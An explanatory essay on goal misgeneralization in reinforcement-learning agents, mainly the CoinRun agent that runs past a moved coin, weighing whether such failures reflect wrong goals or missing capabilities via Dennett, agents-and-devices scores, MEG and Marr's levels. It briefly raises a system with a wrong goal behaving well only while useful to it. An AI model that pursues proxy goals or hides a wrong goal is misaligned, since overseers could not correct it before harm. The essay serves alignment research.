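# Wrong Goal or Missing Capability: How the Classification of AI Failures Depends on Description and Level of Analysis

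## The CoinRun agent and two descriptions of its failure

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour in training, which covers only some of the situations it will later meet. When it does badly in an unfamiliar one, researchers usually explain the failure in one of two ways. They may attribute it to what the system pursues, meaning that it acted skilfully but towards the wrong end (a *goal failure*), or to limits in what the system can perceive, infer, plan or do (a *capability failure*). A *verdict* is the classification of a given failure as one or the other.

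Whether a failure is classified as a wrong goal or a missing capability matters for AI safety because the two seem to threaten different harms. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an incompetent system risks only accidents, whereas a competent system with a wrong goal can use its competence to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. The remedies may differ as well. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a system that plans using one learned part to predict the results of its actions and another to score those results. Better predictions should make the system more competent, but if the scoring is biased, they make it more competent at reaching the wrong results. A repair meant for a capability failure then makes a goal failure worse.

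All this assumes that someone can tell which kind of failure has occurred, but the same failure often fits both descriptions. The example researchers cite most is an agent that plays a simple video game.

### Reinforcement learning and the CoinRun experiment

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An *agent*, usually a neural network, receives an observation of its environment and picks an action, repeating this until the episode ends. Its *policy* is the rule that leads from observations to actions. The designers write a *reward function*, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to achieve. In a simple game, the reward function can express this goal exactly, but the reward affects the network only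 during training. The policies discussed here take in only the observation, so the trained network need not contain a statement of the goal. Training produces a policy that tends to act in ways that earned reward in the training situations. A *distribution shift* is a difference between those situations and the ones the agent meets later, and the training reward does not directly constrain what the policy does after such a shift.

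CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and traps to reach a coin. The software generates each level from scratch, so an agent gains little by memorizing routes. The agent sees the game only as a small image, 64 by 64 pixels in the version that *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 such levels. The agent always started at the left, and the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which ended the episode. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable spot and tested the agent without further training. It avoided enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, occasionally bumping into the coin on the way. The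 behaviour recurred when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the same result with a different agent. In the paper's videos, the agent dodges the monsters and reaches the end, then earns nothing when the episode times out.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to "move right" rather than to move to the coin. Moving right is a *proxy* for the intended goal because it always led to the coin in the training levels, though not in the test levels. They call whatever the agent appears to be optimizing its *behavioural objective*. The term describes what the behaviour achieves and leaves open whether anything inside the network represents that goal. They also allow that other objectives might fit, such as heading for a tall, left-facing wall, which they went on to test.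 They think the main demonstration only requires that some plausible proxy fit the behaviour.

### How much the training levels matter

The failure depends heavily on how much the coin's position varies in training. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, each with a different share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. With a share of just 2%, the agents missed the coin much less often in the test levels, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues instead let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent collected it wherever they put it in testing.

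The 2% figure does not hold for every game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner; in another, the cheese is usually on a dish; in the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Under standard training, agents in the corner and chest games kept following the proxy until about 10% of the training levels separated it from the intended goal. In the dish game, agents stopped following the proxy at about 1%.

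Their theory explains why some such threshold should exist. Training never finds the perfect policy, only one whose average score is within some margin ε of the best possible. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and α is the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. A policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, that policy is good enough, and training may well stop there. Whether it does depends on which policies are easier for the network to learn, which the theorem does not determine. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that seek out the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. These methods lowered the threshold, and in the corner game 1% was enough for all of them.

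Training on a few varied levels can fix the failure, but this improvement would be expected whether the agent had the wrong goal or lacked a capability. The varied levels could give it the right goal, or they could teach it to spot coins in surroundings where it had never seen them.

### Two definitions, and a failure nobody disputes

Langosco and colleagues took the term *goal misgeneralization* from Shah and colleagues but define it a little differently. In their definition, it occurs when an agent earns low reward after a distribution shift because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a reward other than the intended one. Their formal definition depends on whether the behaviour is more probable for a goal-directed system than for one without goals. In *capability misgeneralization*, by contrast, the agent fails to do anything sensible in the new situation.

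Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which the learned program competently pursues an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, still use the core of both definitions, describing an agent that performs competently but pursues unintended goals on unfamiliar inputs.

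Some capability failures are easy to agree on. In a conference presentation, Langosco and colleagues gave the example of a CoinRun agent whose visual input they had corrupted by changing the contrast. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets stuck when the image is flipped. Langosco and colleagues also simulated a policy that follows one fixed path through a grid and moves at random when it starts anywhere else. The behaviour of these agents no longer seems directed at any goal, so nobody is tempted to say that they have adopted a new one, such as standing still or wandering.

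The CoinRun agent's behaviour is coherent, and Brown and Young have evidence that this is common among small game agents. They trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes, some for one object and some for two in succession, and then tested each agent in mazes that held two objects, using 276 different pairings. Nothing in the training specified how to choose between the objects. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairings they had held back. The scores could not have done this if the agents' choices had been erratic.

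That makes it reasonable to talk about what such agents pursue in unfamiliar places, but it does not show what the scores measure. An object might score highly because the agent has come to value it, or because the agent mistakes it for the thing it was trained to reach.

### Wrong goal or missed coin

The same ambiguity affects the CoinRun result. On the *wrong-goal reading*, the agent wants to get to the right-hand end of the level. It never wanted the coin, which merely happened to be there. On the *missed-coin reading*, the agent wants the coin, but it learned what coins look like from levels in which every coin lay beside a wall at the far right. It fails to recognize one that floats in mid-level, and so it heads for the place where coins have always been. ("Wants" is shorthand here. Neither reading needs the agent to have feelings or conscious wishes.)

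Both readings fit everything the agent does in training. They also fit the main test result, since under either one the agent would run past the coin to the end of the level. But the wrong-goal reading makes the episode a goal failure, while the missed-coin reading makes it a failure of perception. That is clearly a capability failure, as it was in the altered-contrast case.

Langosco and colleagues use both descriptions. They introduce the phenomenon with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" when it is somewhere else and therefore navigates competently to the wrong position. This is almost word for word the missed-coin description, and in the next sentence they call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. When they report the experiment, they say the agent learned to move right. Both descriptions fit their definition, which depends only on whether the agent stays capable and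 what it appears to optimize. An agent that overlooks coins and runs right still appears to optimize running right, so anyone who thinks the choice between the descriptions matters needs a criterion beyond the definition.

They do suggest a rough distinction, in which capabilities correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding the reward function. An unrecognized coin doesn't fit neatly into either category. The coin's presence on the third platform is a fact about the environment, but the 10 points an agent would earn by touching that yellow disc are a fact about the reward. An agent that runs past the disc may have missed either fact, or may have registered both without either affecting what it does.

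Part of the trouble is that dividing failures into wrong goals and missing capabilities leaves no separate category for false beliefs. People explain one another's conduct by what they want and believe, as well as by what they can do. Someone waiting for a train on the wrong platform may have a sensible goal and be able to reach the right platform, but be mistaken about which one it is. A two-category scheme has to count that mistake as a failure of either goals or capabilities. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann classify a faulty model of how the world changes as a capability failure and a faulty model of reward as a goal failure. This distinction is clear for a system that has both models, but it helps less with the CoinRun agent, which plays without an explicit model of either kind.

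Even when a system has separable parts, the two kinds of failure can overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets for themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. It accepts the two-way scheme as a sensible abstraction from a behavioural standpoint, but argues that correcting an agent's false beliefs about which targets it can reach reduces both kinds of failure. The agent judges its abilities better and also stops favouring targets it should never have pursued. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) notes that the two failures are often hard to tell apart, and that in real settings a wrong goal may itself lead to a breakdown of capability.

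People disagree about what, if anything, makes one description of the CoinRun agent right and the other wrong. Some say that an agent has a goal only relative to someone's way of explaining it, so the verdict depends on that person's purposes and prior assumptions. Others look inside the agent, where one part of the network may work as a goal and another as a belief, and classify the failure by which part went wrong. Experimenters prefer to change one thing at a time, such as the coin's surroundings, and choose between the descriptions based on how the agent responds. Still others think the answer makes no important difference to safety, because one can ask what a system will do, and how to prevent the harm, without deciding what its goal was.

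## The view that the verdict depends on the describer

An engineer could in principle explain everything the CoinRun agent does by tracing the arithmetic in its network, without mentioning goals. Someone who only wants to predict what it will do in the next level can do so much faster by assuming that it is trying to reach something. On one view, a system has a goal if and only if a description in terms of goals predicts its behavior well, and its goal is whichever one the best such description contains. People may reasonably prefer different descriptions, so a claim about an agent's goal is *observer-relative*, meaning that it is true only given someone's choice of description, purpose or prior assumptions. The verdict that a failure came from a wrong goal or a missing capability is then observer-relative too.

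### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) compares three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its designer built it to do, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably across many situations, and that nothing further is required.

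This seems to attribute beliefs and desires to too many things. Dennett points out that one could say a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and this would correctly predict that it stays put. His answer is that the description adds no predictive power, because anyone giving it already knew that the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

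He also denies that beliefs and goals are merely a matter of the observer's interpretation. Suppose Martians could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something if they did not see that countless other movements, by other people, would also have ordered 500 shares of General Motors and had the same effect on the market. That regularity exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires captures it. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

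Dennett's rules for applying the intentional stance do not settle the CoinRun case, because both readings have a plausible explanation of the kind the rules require. The starting rule is to credit a system with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief, or a bizarre or harmful desire, needs a special explanation of its origin. On the missed-coin reading, the agent falsely believes that there is no coin in mid-level because it had only ever met coins beside a wall. On the wrong-goal reading, it has an odd desire to reach the end of a level where nothing is waiting, because it only ever earned reward there.

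### Two real patterns in the same behaviour

Dennett's later paper *Real Patterns* (1991) explains how several descriptions can fit the same behaviour and all be about something real. It uses the example of pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form stripes with a few stray specks, it is shorter to send "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. A pattern is real, in Dennett's sense, if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

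More than one description can pass this test. Dennett imagines Jones, who uses a simple pattern and accepts many exceptions, and Brown, who uses a complicated pattern with fewer. Both bet on the next dot, allow for their own error rates, and make money. If Brown says his pattern is the real one, Jones can reply that his own is less work and pays as well. Dennett thinks the same can happen when two people interpret someone's beliefs and desires. They may disagree even about important future actions, each may predict some of them correctly, and there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right.

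Dennett's most telling case for this question is in a footnote. Two people agree exactly on everything a machine will do but think it is running different programs. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett says the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

A capability failure is this kind of error, because an action is a mistake only relative to what the system was trying to do. Someone who describes the CoinRun agent as heading for the end of the level will not count running past the coin as a mistake, while someone who describes it as looking for coins will count the same movement as a failure to see one. If Dennett is right about the machine, these two people could agree on every movement the agent will ever make and still classify the failure differently, and no fact would settle which of them is right.

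How often this happens depends on the system. A thermostat's inner state could be about the heat of a room, the water in a tank or the speed of a train, depending on what someone connects it to. Dennett argues that fewer interpretations fit as a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, and that for human beings the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations hardly matters in practice. The CoinRun agent has only one small image to go on and can take only a few actions, so it is much closer to the thermostat.

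### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the intentional stance into a calculation. The paper calls a system a *device* when we describe it by a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when we describe it by a goal that it acts to achieve. Any system can be described either way, and the calculation compares how well the two descriptions do. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. The CoinRun agent has no explicit plan, but on this approach it could still have a goal.

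The observer begins with a list of possible devices and a list of possible goals, and gives each item a prior weight. For an observed path, the observer then works out how probable it would be under each item and takes the weighted average for each list. Call the averages *M*<sub>device</sub> and *M*<sub>agent</sub>. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>).

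Orseau and colleagues calculate how probable a path is for an agent with a given goal by assuming that the agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. They then average over every error rate ε from 0 to 1. If each of *T* steps has a single best move and the agent makes all of them, the path's probability is 1/(*T* + 1).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on paths through a small grid with four coloured balloons, which were the only possible goals. The devices were rules that choose a move from the previous move and the type of cell ahead. The scores are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better prediction. For a path straight to one balloon, the agent descriptions scored 11.3 and the device descriptions 18.2. For 25 steps in circles, the agent score was 37.5 and the device score 18.0. For a path that followed the walls,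 the agent score was 45.6 and the device score 20.1. Avoiding walls was not on the list of possible goals, although Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say that this last system wants to avoid them.

Which descriptions an observer compares can reverse the verdict. On one path, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device descriptions scored 64.5 and agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.1. Lower scores mean a better fit, so an observer who considered only fixed-goal agents would call the system a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score fell to 30.3, and the same path became strong evidence of an agent. They accept this sort of dependence, and say that whether to call something an agent is relative to the observer's prior knowledge and to how efficiently the observer can apply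 each kind of explanation.

### The gridworld test of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison: besides earning low reward in the test environment, the policy must follow paths that are, on average, more probable under the agent descriptions than under the device descriptions. They checked the definition on simulated paths in a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with these results:

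| Path | Agent score | Device score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal, in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the old position, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Mostly random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation clearly separates the policy that walks to the wrong place from the one that wanders. If the logarithms are natural ones, as in Orseau and colleagues' paper, the gap between 14.1 and 30 means that the agent descriptions made the wrong-goal path about eight million times more probable. For the capability failure, the gap was much smaller. But the calculation detects purposeful movement, not failure. The successful policy in the last row moves just as purposefully, so only the low reward marks the walk to the old position as a failure.

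Langosco and colleagues' list of possible goals had one reward for each accessible square and one for the goal wherever it was, all with equal prior weight. The test assumes that an agent that wants the goal will head for its true position, apart from random slips. If an agent wants the goal but walks to its old position because it believes the goal is still there, the calculation can only score it as wanting that square. This is a limit of the test rather than of the whole approach, because Orseau and colleagues' general framework allows for an agent with an imperfect model of its environment.

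### Adding false beliefs to the hypotheses

A small example shows the effect of adding the missing hypothesis. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a winding corridor, with 20 squares on either side. In training, the goal was always at the left end. In the test, it is at the right end, but the agent walks 20 steps to the left.

For an agent that wants the left-hand square, every step is the one best move, so the path has probability 1/21. For an agent that wants the goal and knows where it is, every step is a mistake. With three wrong moves to choose from each time, the probability is 1/21 × (1/3)<sup>20</sup>, or about 1 in 73 billion. An observer with only these two hypotheses will be practically certain that the agent wants the left-hand square. But an agent that wants the goal and believes it is still on the left would take exactly the same steps, so its path also has probability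 1/21. The path cannot favour either explanation over the other, and the odds between them depend only on the prior weights:

odds of wrong goal to false belief = P(wants the old square) : P(wants the goal) × P(believes it has not moved, if it wants the goal).

Three people judge the same walk. Anna gives half her confidence to the intended goal and spreads the other half evenly over the 40 squares, much as Langosco and colleagues do. Ben also gives half to the intended goal, but puts the other half on the only square that fits what the agent did in training. Clara trusts the training more, and thinks an agent that has only ever found the goal on the left may well fail to detect that the goal has moved.

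| | Wants the old square | Wants the goal | Would believe it has not moved | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.25% | 50% | 10% | 4 to 1 for a false belief |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10 to 1 for a wrong goal |
| Clara | 20% | 80% | 50% | 2 to 1 for a false belief |

Anna's weights are hard to defend, since she ignores what the training showed. Ben and Clara both have sensible reasons, and they still reach opposite verdicts. Watching more walks of this kind will not bring them together. Orseau and colleagues point out that prior bias normally fades as evidence accumulates, but that requires hypotheses that predict different things, and these two predict the same steps at any length. (The difficulty is a small case of a general one in inferring both a reward and a way of planning from behaviour.)

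All three would agree that the system is an agent, because the hypothesis that it had a false belief also assumes that it is an agent. The episode is therefore still goal misgeneralization under the formal definition, whoever is right. They would disagree about what goal the agent was pursuing. Langosco and colleagues say that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

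### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

In the more recent *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett, but their measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), does not use the list of devices. It counts a system as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming the system pursues that goal predicts its choices better than random guessing does.

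Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. To score the mouse, one first picks a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each average utility a mouse could achieve, one then finds the most random policy that achieves it. The resulting model mice range from perfect to hopeless, so a clumsy mouse can still count as wanting cheese. In this simple case, when the cheese is on side *s*, a model mouse makes move *d* with probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of *d* given *s*), where β sets how reliably it picks the better move.

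The model that best predicts the real mouse also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, with β = ln 2. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG for cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the result came about by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign when the mouse runs away.

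The measure models incompetence only as randomness, so it cannot always separate goals from capabilities. The error rate ε in the agents-and-devices calculation has the same limitation. An agent that fails to recognize coins away from walls makes the same mistake every time, and a method that treats all incapacity as noise will misclassify that consistent mistake as the pursuit of something else. In the CoinRun test levels, the agent would score high for reaching the end and low for reaching the coin, whether it had the wrong goal or failed to recognize the coin.

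MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge how much a MEG score depends on the person who computes it. Given a flexible enough class of utility functions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring how far a language model is directed at the text it produces would reveal little. The score may be misleadingly low if the investigator does not think to measure the variable that the system pursues. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first move takes them into different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and suggest that experiments with interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

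### Rajcic and Søgaard's case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that this kind of dependence rules out any objective measure of goal-directedness. They argue that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property that the system has by itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with awkward cases for MEG. If the cheese is removed, every strategy is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero whenever a system cannot affect the utility in question. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. They also consider replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse's choice affects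 the outcome then depends, they say, on how one sets up the model.

These cases weaken the definition less than they seem to. If every policy earns the same utility, the definition yields zero however one draws the model, and MacDermott and colleagues state that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. But the missing cheese does show that the score differs from the goal. A mouse that searches an empty maze may want cheese very much, even though its MEG for cheese is zero. Anyone who says that the mouse wants cheese is relying on something other than the score.

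Rajcic and Søgaard's argument from granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything to eat, and it may want it now or be willing to have it later. Adding a condition to any goal stated as a list of conditions gives a narrower goal, and the behaviour may fit both. MacDermott and colleagues' own experiment illustrates this. They enlarged the target area in a small grid, so that reaching any part of it earned the reward, and computed MEG for policies that were optimal for that reward. MEG for the actual reward fell as the target grew, because succeeding by accident became easier. When they instead used a network to find the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, MEG stayed high. The policies always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better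 than the actual reward did.

The CoinRun agent also has neighbouring goals of this kind: the end of the level, movement to the right, a tall wall, and a coin beside a wall. The last makes the verdict especially difficult, because one person may call it a strange goal, while another may call it the ordinary goal of getting coins combined with a faulty idea of what coins look like. Rajcic and Søgaard nevertheless accept that the measures can be useful tools if researchers state the assumptions behind them and use them in suitable settings.

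### Better and worse descriptions

Some descriptions are still better than others. Once an observer has fixed the hypotheses and the prior weights, the probability of a path can be calculated, and many descriptions fit poorly. For example, "wanting a balloon" was a poor description of the system that went round in circles. Dennett contrasts interpretation with astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns. He also thinks the principles of interpretation can refute a particular hypothesis when its defenders have to keep inventing stranger beliefs to save it. Tyler Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's, on which a system really has a pattern only if a short program can carry out the interpretation. This would exclude interpretations that depend mostly on the interpreter's ingenuity.

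The kind of disagreement also matters. The philosopher Donald Davidson, as Dennett reports, compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature and never really conflict. Dennett rejects the comparison because rival interpretations can predict different actions. When they do, further observation may favour one of them. The choice is left to the observer only if each interpretation continues indefinitely to predict some actions better than the other. The two readings of the CoinRun agent have not reached that point. They make the same predictions about the levels described so far, but they might make different ones about a level where the coin stands beside a wall in the middle. Ben and Clara, too, are stuck only as long as all they see is the agent walking left.

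The need to predict behaviour in new situations also challenges the view. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), the AI Alignment Forum user jbkjr argues that researchers should stop debating whether an AI system is an agent and ask how well the intentional stance predicts it, given what they know. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, objected in a comment that worries about AI are about how it will behave in circumstances nobody has yet seen. A description that fits past behaviour does not explain why it should continue to fit in those circumstances. jbkjr replied that one can demand a description that also works in new situations, but conceded that finding one requires further assumptions about the system's architecture and what its training makes it likely to learn. Shah agreed. Those assumptions can be false whatever the describer's purposes are.

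## The view that the agent's inner workings decide

Ben and Clara saw only the agent's steps, so they could not settle whether it wanted the left-hand square or was mistaken about where its goal was. A car's navigation system shows why someone might hope to settle this by looking inside the agent. Suppose the system takes the driver to a building that the company has moved out of. Someone may have typed in the old address, or the destination may be "head office" and the map still puts head office there. The route is the same either way, but the device stores its destination separately from its map, so a mechanic can read both and see which is wrong.

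On this view, a goal is a state inside a system that steers what it does, and whether a failure counts as a wrong goal or a missing capability depends on which inner part went wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard reject the view. They connect it with a tradition in the philosophy of action, going back to Donald Davidson, in which a person's reasons are causes of their actions. On Dennett's account, by contrast, a reason only has to be the best explanation someone could give.

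### The case for looking inside

If the driver misses a turning, the navigation system finds a new route to the same stored address. The stored address explains why many different routes end at one place. Unlike a summary of past routes, it also gives a reason to expect the same destination from a street where nobody has tested the device. An inner state can also exist without showing in behaviour, as it may in a mouse whose maze contains no cheese.

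Behaviour can also be misleading about a system's goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a system with the right goal may keep failing because it lacks an ability. A system with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as that is useful to it, so there is no failure to classify until it has caused harm. If an inner state could reveal the goal before then, there would be a strong practical reason to look for that state.

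This view is harder to apply to trained networks, because training does not label their parts the way an engineer labelled the navigation system's place for the destination. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe the idea that a network might have a "goal-slot", a part that holds an objective for the rest to optimize, and they cite reasons to doubt it. One is a 2016 finding that a common type of deep network behaves like a collection of short, fairly independent paths, which seems to leave little room for the long chains of steps needed to search for the best action. That finding concerns a single pass through a network, though, and a language model that writes out its reasoning makes many passes.

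### Marr's three levels

"Looking inside" can mean several things. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a machine that processes information, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

The *computational level* concerns what the machine does and why. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what people expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for the goods in two piles should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition. The *algorithmic level* concerns how the machine does it. The register might represent prices in decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum is more than 9. The *implementation level* concerns the physical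 parts. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register but use none of the same parts.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, and some phenomena need explaining at only one or two of them. The spot people see after staring at a light bulb is explained mainly by the eye's physical mechanism. But when a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two positions, a satisfying explanation has to include the fact that the drawing fits two different cubes.

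Suppose a cash register gives the total of 37 and 25 as 52. At the computational level, it computes a function slightly different from addition, in which each column is added separately. At the algorithmic level, it follows the usual procedure for addition with the carrying step missing. At the implementation level, a wire between two columns has broken. All three descriptions are true, but the first resembles a goal failure, because the machine flawlessly does something other than what the shop wanted. The other two resemble capability failures.

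The figure 52 is a mistake because the customer owes 62, not because of anything in the wiring. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that to explain why a mechanism computes one function and not another, one has to look outside it, at its environment and the tasks it has to perform there. They say most commentators overlook this part of Marr's computational level. Their example is a brain circuit that mathematically integrates signals about the velocity of the eyes to produce signals about their position. Integration is the appropriate operation because the position of a real eye is the integral of its velocity. So even someone who holds that the inner workings decide how a failure is classified needs facts about the environment to say that anything failed.

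### The levels applied to CoinRun

At the computational level, the trained CoinRun network turns images into moves that take the player right, past the obstacles. The designers wanted a function that takes the player to the coin, so this looks like a goal failure.

But the answer changes if the system is the whole learning process instead of the network it produced. As *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) recounts, *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) applied Marr's levels this way to an earlier type of game-playing system. The computational level was the task of choosing actions that maximize the given reward, and the algorithmic level was the learning algorithm. In CoinRun, the reward is for getting the coin. On this description, the learning process had the right objective throughout but failed to learn a policy that achieves it everywhere, which sounds more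 like a capability failure.

At the algorithmic level, the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained has a large network that processes the image and feeds two smaller ones. The *actor* gives a probability to each possible move. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the algorithm makes a move more likely if the outcome was better than the critic had estimated, and less likely if it was worse. During testing, only the actor's output affects what the player does.

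The implementation level concerns what the parts of the network respond to. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the internal state of a CoinRun agent does not represent the coin. If nothing in the network responds to coins, the agent seems unable to see them, which would be a capability failure. The failure is harder to classify at the algorithmic level, because the actor and the critic learned different things.

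### The critic, the actor and the permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues first tested what the critic had learned to value. They gave it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared its estimates. These were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They also mapped how much a small change in each pixel would alter the critic's estimate. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. They treat these maps cautiously because the direction of an effect was often hard to interpret, and dangerous buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. The maps also don't rule out that the coin had some influence. The average estimates are better evidence, and they suggest that the critic had learned to assign high value to the place where coins used to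 be.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable, so the player could walk through it. An actor pursuing what the critic valued should have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and fell as the player went on. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor pursues "move right" while the critic's proxy is the wall, and call the actor's objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

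This is good evidence that the agent was not heading for the wall. It does not rule out the missed-coin reading, because an agent that wanted a coin and expected to find it as far right as possible would also keep going. It is also not very surprising that the actor did not turn back. Training episodes ended at the coin, so the actor had never been beyond the wall or earned anything by returning.

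If a goal is whatever steers behaviour, the agent's goal must be in the actor, because the agent would play exactly as before if someone deleted the critic after training. But the actor contains no obvious ranking of outcomes. It turns images into moves, and "move right" is an observer's summary of those moves, much like the descriptions that Dennett and Orseau and colleagues discuss. Nothing found inside the agent so far resembles the address in the navigation system.

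The critic ranks situations, as one would expect a goal to do, but its ranking has no effect on the tested agent's moves. It is also unclear whether such a ranking is a goal, because the critic's output is a forecast of future reward. An estimate of 5 points might mean a certain prize of 5 or an even chance of a prize of 10, so the number combines how good an outcome is with how likely the agent is to reach it. If the critic gives a high estimate beside a wall with no coin, the same estimate can be described as valuing the wrong thing, which sounds like a goal failure, or as wrongly predicting that 10 points are on the way, which sounds like a false belief.

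The same problem arises in agents that propose their own targets, because judging a target is itself a capability, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* points out.

The answer also depends on how the agent is built. Some agents have no separate actor and take whichever action has the highest estimated value. If such an agent overvalued the end wall, that value would directly steer its behaviour, and the case for calling it the agent's goal would be much stronger. Langosco and colleagues' agent shows that the part that looks most like a goal may not be the part in control.

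### Probes for goals

Most trained networks have no part called the critic, so researchers look for goals in their *activations*, the numbers a network's units produce as they process an input. They usually use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain information about what the label describes.

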